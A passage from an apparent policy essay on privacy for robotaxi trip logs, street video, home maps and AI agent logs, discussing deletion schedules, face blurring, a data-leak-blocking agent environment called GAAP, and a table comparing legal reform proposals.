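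For agents, *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that intercepts each request an agent makes to another service, traces whether it contains the user's private data and blocks any disclosure the user has not permitted. The clinic's form would get the patient's name and preferred time, but not the old email about symptoms unless the patient agreed. GAAP treats the prompt as public, so users need to leave private details out of it. It also saves their permissions, which could show that the patient shared medical data with the clinic. It would therefore protect the patient better from an agent that discloses too much than from a warrant to the agent's operator.

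Deletion is the most useful design rule for street video. By the earlier estimates, a fleet of 1,000 cars might film the woman about 170 times in a month of walking to and from work. If the operator deleted ordinary video after seven days, it would hold only about 40 of those sightings at any time. Police could still ask for video of a recent assault, but they would lose some cases, as they did in San Francisco. Some innocent people would also lose video that could help clear them. In Mesa, police closed a man's case after watching Waymo video that had not yet been deleted.

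Safety engineers also have reasons to keep recordings. If they discover months later that the cars misjudge cyclists at dusk, they may want old examples. They may also need unblurred faces, since where a pedestrian is looking can help show whether she is about to cross. But these reasons don't justify keeping a clear picture of everyone who walked into a clinic. An operator could keep recordings of crashes and near misses for years and delete the uneventful hours. It could also keep lidar longer than video, because people are harder to recognise in lidar.

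Deleting all trips on the same schedule reveals less than deleting only those to sensitive places. In 2022 Google announced that it would automatically remove visits to medical clinics from Location History. A robotaxi company could do the same with drop-off points, but a detective might notice the gap in an otherwise complete log and ask about it.

The table compares what the proposals would do for the four records.

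| Proposal | Trip log | Bystander's image | Home map | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the third-party doctrine | Probably protects it | No change | Probably protects it | Probably protects it |
| Treat data as the user's property | Depends on the operator's terms | Almost no help | Fairly strong | Strong if the user controls it |
| Ask whether the user had a real choice | Protects the route better than the destination | May protect a month of clips, but not one | Protects automatic mapping | Weak for typed prompts |
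| Protect data held under a duty of loyalty | Weak | No help | Possible | Strong |
| Judge sensor networks as systems | Helps against fleet-wide searches | Strong | Little effect | Little effect |
| Relax standing and state action | Helps if the operator volunteers it | Lets more people challenge fleet searches | Helps if the maker volunteers it | Restricts reports to police |
| Ban government purchases | Only if someone sells it | Only if the ban covers street images | Only if someone sells it | Only if someone sells it |
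| Require a warrant for vehicle and robot recordings | Strong | Strong if it covers everyone recorded | Strong | No effect |
| Privilege or warrant rule for AI conversations | No effect | No effect | No effect | Strong for the user, weaker for correspondents |
| Limit later use | Some help | Prevents later face searches | Some help | Some help |
| Notify people and publish counts | Works through the account | Needs public notice by place and time | Works through the account | Works for the user, not for correspondents |
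| Delete sooner | Strong for old trips | Strong against long-term tracking | Strong for old maps | Strong for old conversations |
| Blur faces permanently | No effect | Good, though clothes may identify her | Helps guests on video | No effect |
| Store on the device or encrypt with the user's key | Little effect, as the operator owns the car | Little effect | Strong | Strong if the agent also runs locally |
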